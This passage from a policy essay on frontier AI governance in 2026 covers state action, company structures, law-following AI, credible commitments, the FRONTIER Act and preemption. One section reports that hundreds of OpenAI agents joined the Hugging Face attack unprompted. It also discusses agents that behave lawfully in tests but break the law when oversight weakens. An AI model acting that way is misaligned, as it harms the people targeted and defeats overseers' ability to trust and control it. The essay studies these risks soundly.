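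State governments can act when the federal government won't. California and New York passed AI safety laws while the White House campaigned against state regulation, and Democrats won attorney general offices in five more states in November. State officials do not answer to the president, so they are useful when federal officials and a developer are too close. But Congress can override state laws, and the states have little control over military or intelligence work.

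### Competitors, employees and company structures

Competition limits what one developer can demand from the government and makes it less likely that a small group will have the only advanced model. It does less to protect developers from the government, as OpenAI's quick agreement with the Department of War showed. But officials find it harder to form a single alliance with a divided industry, and in the New York primary, Anthropic's allies and OpenAI's investors spent millions against each other.

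Employees can refuse work that their employers would accept. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract expire. Other companies continued the work, so the protest changed Google's conduct more than the Pentagon's.

Employees can also protect an executive from a company's formal checks. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run a company without staff. Davidson and his co-authors' argument implies that a threat to resign will carry less weight if AI takes over more of the research.

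Two attorneys general later strengthened OpenAI's structure. The company had planned to end its non-profit's control but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. That October they allowed a restructuring on several conditions:

- The non-profit keeps the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors.
- Its safety committee can stop the release of a model.
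- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

Because officials outside the company can enforce these conditions, OpenAI can't quietly drop them. But the attorneys general must first learn about a violation.

Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust may therefore be better able to resist ordinary commercial pressure than to resist a determined group of owners.

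There is no public record of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust stopping a release that management wanted. Both are designed more to restrain the pursuit of profit than to resist a government. If a president and a chief executive agreed on an abusive secret project, trustees without security clearances might never hear of it.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might have refused an illegal order, developers could build it to refuse such orders too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that obey them. An agent would serve its user loyally, but only within the law. Having these duties would not give it the rights of a person.

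The alternative to a law-following agent is what *Law-Following AI* calls an "AI henchman", which breaks the law when the benefits to its user outweigh the risks, such as being caught by the police. A government staffed by henchmen would have fewer people to refuse an unlawful order, and legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from being sued afterwards. The paper therefore suggests that in government and other high-stakes settings, users should have to show that an agent follows the law before they deploy it.

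The proposal gives priority to central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongful harm to others. It would let an agent take some legal risks rather than require perfect obedience to every rule. Its supporters think this is technically plausible because models can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, so programmers don't have to turn each one into code.

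Getting agents to obey the law reliably is harder. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Hernandez Delgado finds legal precedents for giving duties to entities without full personhood but doubts that current training methods can make compliance last. An agent might behave lawfully during tests and break the law when oversight weakens. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the Hugging Face attack without being told to, which gives her doubts some support.

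Deciding what counts as illegal is the deeper problem, because each possible judge has a serious defect:

- **Government lawyers** can approve what their superiors want. In 2002 the US Justice Department advised that the CIA could lawfully use waterboarding, and it withdrew one of the underlying opinions two years later.
- **The developer** would gain a veto over public policy, which is what the Department of War objected to in Anthropic's limits.
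- **The model** would have to settle questions that divide judges, as Anthropic's case did.
- **A court** has the authority to decide but can't rule on every order an agent receives.

A rule requiring AI agents to refuse orders should cover only clear violations, such as defying a court order, falsifying an election result or using force to stop Congress from meeting. In doubtful cases, the agent could continue with steps that are easy to reverse, but would need a named official's written approval for anything else. It would also report the order to somebody outside the chain of command. A court or a bipartisan congressional committee would be safer than the usual choice, the department's inspector general, because the president cannot dismiss judges or members of Congress. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

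In principle, a model that refused only unlawful orders would be compatible with a contract for "all lawful uses". But until Congress or a higher court changes the D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA, a developer that trained a military model to refuse such orders could give the government grounds to exclude it.

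## What would make the relationship predictable?

A developer that trains a model to refuse unlawful orders has to guess how officials will treat that safeguard a year later. Officials could promise to leave it alone, but the promise is hard to believe if they can break it without consequences. A credible commitment is a promise that others trust because breaking it would bring serious penalties or be legally impossible. Economists have studied for decades why governments struggle to make such commitments, but their explanations apply only partly to AI developers.

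### Why governments break their promises

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a well-meaning government can have good reason to break its word. One of their examples is patents, which promise inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will invest in research. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, so the government is tempted to withdraw the protection. Inventors foresee this and invest less. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that was best when the government made its promise is no longer best when the time comes to keep it.

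AI developers face a similar risk. Officials want companies to show them new models early, so they promise a quick and voluntary review. When a capable model arrives, the same officials could gain by holding it back until the company accepts looser terms for military use.

Time inconsistency can also weaken a government's threats. In another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government says it will not protect houses on a flood plain. People build there anyway, because they know the government will put up flood defences once families have moved in. A threat to stop a dangerous model likewise becomes harder to carry out as hospitals and banks come to depend on the model, which gives its developer a reason to get it widely adopted quickly.

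Raymond Vernon described a different problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies. Before it invests, a mining company can demand low taxes or go to another country. Once it has paid for the mine, it cannot move it, and the host government can raise taxes or seize the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Chile nationalised its large American-owned copper mines in 1971.

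A data centre resembles a mine because its owner cannot move it, but a model loses much of its value within months. A state that puts pressure on a developer over today's model will still want the next one, and Vernon thought companies with fast-changing technology were less exposed to such pressure than mines. Bargaining power can also shift towards the company. The Department of War spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it had sunk costs of its own.

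Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) looks for a remedy in English history. The Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend them money, repaid it late or not at all, and dismissed inconvenient judges. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxes and borrowing, and the king gradually lost his power over the judges. Lenders now had allies who could block a default. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

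Historians dispute how much the constitution explains. Gregory Clark found no matching change in returns on private investments. David Stasavage argued that lenders trusted the government mainly when the Whigs, the party many of them supported, were in power. If he is right, a legal safeguard is reliable only while the coalition supporting it is strong.

A presidential order resembles a king's promise because the president or a successor can revoke it. A statute that courts enforce is closer to the settlement after 1688. The comparison with England is limited, however, because its creditors wanted the government never to default, whereas the public needs the state to remain able to stop a dangerous model. The state therefore has to commit to a procedure for using its power, without promising never to use it.

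### What arbitrary power does to safety

An example shows why the public should care whether officials use such a power predictably. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 10 units of money and a suspension of its model would cost it 100. The developer compares the cost of the safeguard with the expected loss it prevents, which is 100 times the reduction in the chance of suspension.

| How officials use the power | Chance of suspension without the safeguard | Chance with it | Expected saving | Net result after paying 10 |
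|---|---|---|---|---|
| They mostly suspend unsafe models | 30% | 5% | 25 | Gain of 15 |
| They ignore safety | 15% | 15% | 0 | Loss of 10 |
| They treat the safeguard as defiance | 15% | 20% | −5 | Loss of 15 |

The safeguard is worth buying only if it cuts the chance of suspension by more than 10 percentage points. If officials ignore safety when deciding on suspensions, a harsher penalty doesn't help. A suspension that cost 1,000 would frighten the developer more, but the safeguard still wouldn't make it less likely. If spending 5 on lobbying cut the chance from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, the developer would gain more from lobbying than from safety work.

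The last row resembles a military supplier's position after the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, in which the court counted the refusals Anthropic had trained into its models as evidence against the company.

Arbitrary suspensions do less damage when they are equally likely with or without the safeguard. If political suspensions added 10 points to both figures in the first row, the chances would be 40 per cent and 15 per cent, and the safeguard would still lower the risk by 25 points. This would make the business less attractive, but the developer would have just as much reason to be careful. Real developers also fear lawsuits and lost customers, and nobody knows the true probabilities, so the example cannot be used to estimate the size of arbitrary power's effect on a company, only its direction.

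### Six arrangements against the five tests

The table applies the five tests adapted from Fuller to the main arrangements of 2026.

| Arrangement | Known trigger | Named decision-maker | Deadline | Stated reasons | Independent review with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon exclusion of Anthropic | No: no earlier rule treated an open contract limit as a supply chain risk | Yes: the Secretary of War | No: the exclusion has no end date | Partly: a four-page memorandum followed the public announcement | Partly: two courts reviewed the measures and disagreed |
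| June export order | No: Commerce had published no threshold | Yes: the Commerce Secretary | No: the order lasted until negotiations ended it | Partly: the letter cited foreign military use, without public evidence | Partly: a customer sued, but the order ended first |
| August framework | No: the framework is unpublished | Partly: the NSA Director designates models, but several officials review them | Partly: 30 days for access, no limit for the whole process | No: officials share assessments only "as appropriate" | No: the executive order creates no enforceable right |
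| White House Accord | No: no stated event leads to official action | Partly: a board committee oversees repairs, but no official has a role | Partly: there are dates for setting up controls, none for fixing faults | No: the findings stay inside the company | No: the Accord has no legal force |
| California's shutdown proposal | Partly: it defines the severity of a catastrophe, but not how likely it must be | No: it gives the power to "the state" | Partly: the order ends with the danger, but on no fixed date | Partly: officials need compelling evidence, but no duty to publish reasons is known | Yes: the developer can go to court at once |
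| EU AI Act | Yes: 10^25 operations bring the main duties, and a serious risk allows restrictions | Yes: the European Commission | No: an investigation can run indefinitely | Yes: EU law requires reasons for binding decisions | Yes: the EU's courts can annul a decision |

No arrangement fully passes the deadline test, probably because officials give up the most leverage by accepting a deadline. The two American actions that hurt Anthropic fully pass only the named decision-maker test, and an official gives up almost nothing by meeting it.

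The EU AI Act scores best, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August, so its score rests more on legal texts than on experience. California's score is for a proposal that lawmakers could improve or weaken. The White House Accord scores badly partly because the tests concern public powers and the Accord gives officials none. A developer has little to fear from it directly, but the public cannot foresee what would happen if an auditor found a serious fault.

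### Thresholds and advance rulings

Most of the tools that could raise these scores are in the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and place extra duties on those with large revenues and development budgets. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the decision and the reasons for it. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication, so a company starting a training run would know which thresholds apply for at least that long.

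The July text lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers from sudden new duties. But if better methods let a company build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring that company under the law.

In an advance ruling, an agency tells a company how it will apply a rule before the company commits its money. American taxpayers can ask the Internal Revenue Service how it will tax a planned transaction, and the agency is normally bound by its answer if the taxpayer described the facts accurately. The export bureau's published opinions gave developers a weaker assurance. They had treated remote access to software as something other than an export, yet the June letter restricted it.

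A useful ruling for AI would name the model version and bind officials for perhaps six months, unless the developer had concealed something or new evidence of danger appeared. Officials would need enough technical staff to answer quickly. They would also have to publish the principle behind each ruling, or large companies with good lawyers would build up a body of law that start-ups could not see.

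### Deadlines, reasons and courts

A deadline needs a rule for what happens if officials miss it. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials neither ask for more information nor go to court in that time, the companies may go ahead.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar default for the most capable models. CAISSI would have to evaluate them before public release, within a period set by statute. If the evaluation was late, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI has an interest in avoiding delay, but the default adds little risk to its plan, because CAISSI could only recommend changes even if a model did badly in the evaluation.

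The American AI Security Act has the same default, but it matters more there because the NSA's recommendations would generally be binding. A short-staffed agency could accidentally allow the release of a dangerous model. A safer default would allow release to vetted defenders after 30 days and to everyone after 60, unless officials had asked a court to intervene.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power shows how the remaining tools could work together. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, in these steps:

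1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after hearing the developer unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that the evidence is adequate.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.
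4. A final order needs written findings and lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days.

Without a renewal, a stop could last at most 135 days. A renewal would require a new finding because officials can renew an emergency out of habit. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

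Officials can give reasons for their decisions even when some of the evidence is secret. Under the bill, Congress would receive every order within three days, unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. The August framework could separate material in the same way, with the sensitive evidence going to developers' staff who hold security clearances.

Court review is the weak point, because no court may examine whether a provisional order is justified until there is a final order. Before then, a developer may argue only that the law itself is unconstitutional. An order as short as the 18-day one in June could end before any judge sees the evidence. The Secretary may also choose the officer who conducts the hearing. Congress could fix both problems by letting a judge review a provisional order after 14 days, while the order stays in force.

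The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The commitment would be enforceable, since a developer could sue over any action that bypassed the procedure. But officials could still restrict a model on other grounds. The June letter cited foreign military intelligence, and Hegseth cited the supply chain. To prevent this, Congress would have to apply similar deadlines and court review to export letters about models and to exclusions under FASCSA.

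### Fixed rules that age and invite gaming

The main objection to fixed rules is Bremmer's argument that AI outpaces them. The FRONTIER Act came seven weeks after the June discussion draft, which was fast for Congress, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, but the House had still not passed the bill by December. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task a model can complete would grow roughly thirtyfold between two-yearly reviews, doubling about five times.

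Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be hard to change outside emergencies, and suggested that new fiscal and monetary rules might take effect only after two years. That delay would make AI rules credible, but they would be outdated by the time they took effect. It would be better to put the procedure in a statute and the technical numbers in regulations. The agency could review the numbers every six months and give perhaps 60 days' notice of a change. Developers would then know when the numbers might change, though not what the new ones would be.

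Companies can also organize themselves to stay just outside a rule. The June draft's revenue test of $500 million a year would have missed a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. The July bill lowers the revenue figure to $50 million over three years and adds a test of at least $1 billion in development spending, but a company must meet both conditions. A laboratory with no revenue would still avoid the duties of a large developer, including the annual audit. It would be subject to emergency orders, which apply to anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold.

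Other ways of gaming the bill are easier to prevent. The bill counts the computing power used for later modifications as well as the original training, so a developer could not evade it by splitting one large run into two small ones. An emergency order would normally cover modified versions of the model too, which would stop a company from getting around the order by renaming the model.

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow gives a more basic reason to doubt detailed rules. A precise rule takes more work to write than a general standard such as "unreasonable risk" but less work to apply, so it is most worthwhile when many people face the same situation. Few companies release frontier models, and each release is different, which favours standards. Advance rulings make a standard easier to apply by turning it into a precise answer for one model.

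Published thresholds will not cover every danger, so the state needs a reserve power for unforeseen ones. The vaguer the trigger for that power, the stricter its other limits should be. For example, an official who stops a model for an unforeseen reason could have 14 days to persuade a judge, while one applying a published threshold could have longer.

### When a developer changes its own promise

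Developers' promises can be as time-inconsistent as governments'. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy and pledged to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum over military use. It removed the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

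There is a serious argument for the change, because a careful developer that stops while its competitors continue loses influence and may not make the world any safer. But a pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage, and the new condition removes the pledge then. The condition would also be hard for outsiders to check, because the size of Anthropic's lead depends on models that competitors have not released.

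Under the five tests, the old pledge had a published trigger but no independent review with a remedy. Anthropic wrote the rule, could amend it and judged its own compliance. Officials who relied on the pledge when planning their own safeguards had no more protection than Anthropic had against an export letter.

The FRONTIER Act would give such policies some legal force. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and comply with it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. A developer could still weaken its framework to the federal minimum, and would have up to 30 days after a major change to publish a justification. Requiring the justification 90 days before the change would give customers and officials time to respond.

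If promises are binding, companies may make fewer of them. WilmerHale already advises its clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. A legal minimum is therefore necessary, and it would also address Anthropic's worry about competitors. If the law required every developer to pause at the same published threshold, none would fall behind an American rival by obeying, though foreign developers could continue.

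### What the new Congress can pass

By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 seats to Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027. They need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Wiblin notes that overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 House members, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

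Some measures could avoid that contest. Wiblin thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might win large majorities in both parties. He also suggests adding funds for CAISSI to legislation that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Funds for more staff would make every deadline easier to meet, which would help predictability even without new powers. However, AP found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could reach a final bill. National Law Review expects that comprehensive legislation may have to wait until after the 2028 election unless there is a major incident.

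The election has already led to proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes by 1 December, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may proceed without him. Doing so would please many Democrats but make it harder to find the Republican votes she needs.

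Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer presented their SAFE AI Act on the same day. One of the three is a Republican, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) stresses support from both parties. The act is still an outline, so nobody can yet check its emergency power against the wording of a bill.

### The dispute over state laws

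Both proposals depend on an argument about preemption, the power of a federal rule to override state laws on the same matter. A federal ceiling would prevent states from adding stricter rules, while a federal floor would override only weaker ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then tried to get a similar result through an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court.

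Companies have a fair case for a ceiling. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 131 state AI laws passed in 2025, and each may define its terms differently. The association also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions, so the number of laws is better evidence than the budget estimate.

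Opponents reply that a ceiling would leave dangers unregulated if Congress failed to keep it up to date. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The White House had opposed his transparency bill as "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*), and it died in the state senate. Bullock (2026, *Congress Should Do Something*) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

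The July version of the FRONTIER Act overrides fewer state laws, but the override has no expiry date and its scope is unclear. The bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. The word "new" might spare existing laws, yet Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53. The list does not include state emergency stops, so California might keep a shutdown power but lose the incident reports it would need to decide when to use it.

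Trahan's revision would make federal law a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That is easy to decide for a deadline, since 48 hours is stricter than 72, but harder for rules on auditors. One state might assign auditors at random, while federal law lets developers choose them from a licensed list with stricter qualifications. Congress could have the Under Secretary rule on each state law within 60 days, allow appeals to court, and keep the state law in force in the meantime. Developers would then face several sets of rules but would know which ones applied.

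Trump could still veto a floor. Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, would reject a ceiling. Wiblin thinks only another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack could change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override him. Wiblin also warns that an angry public might then welcome interference with developers for its own sake. Limits on official power would be hard to add to a bill while the public was that angry, so their supporters have reason to draft them beforehand.
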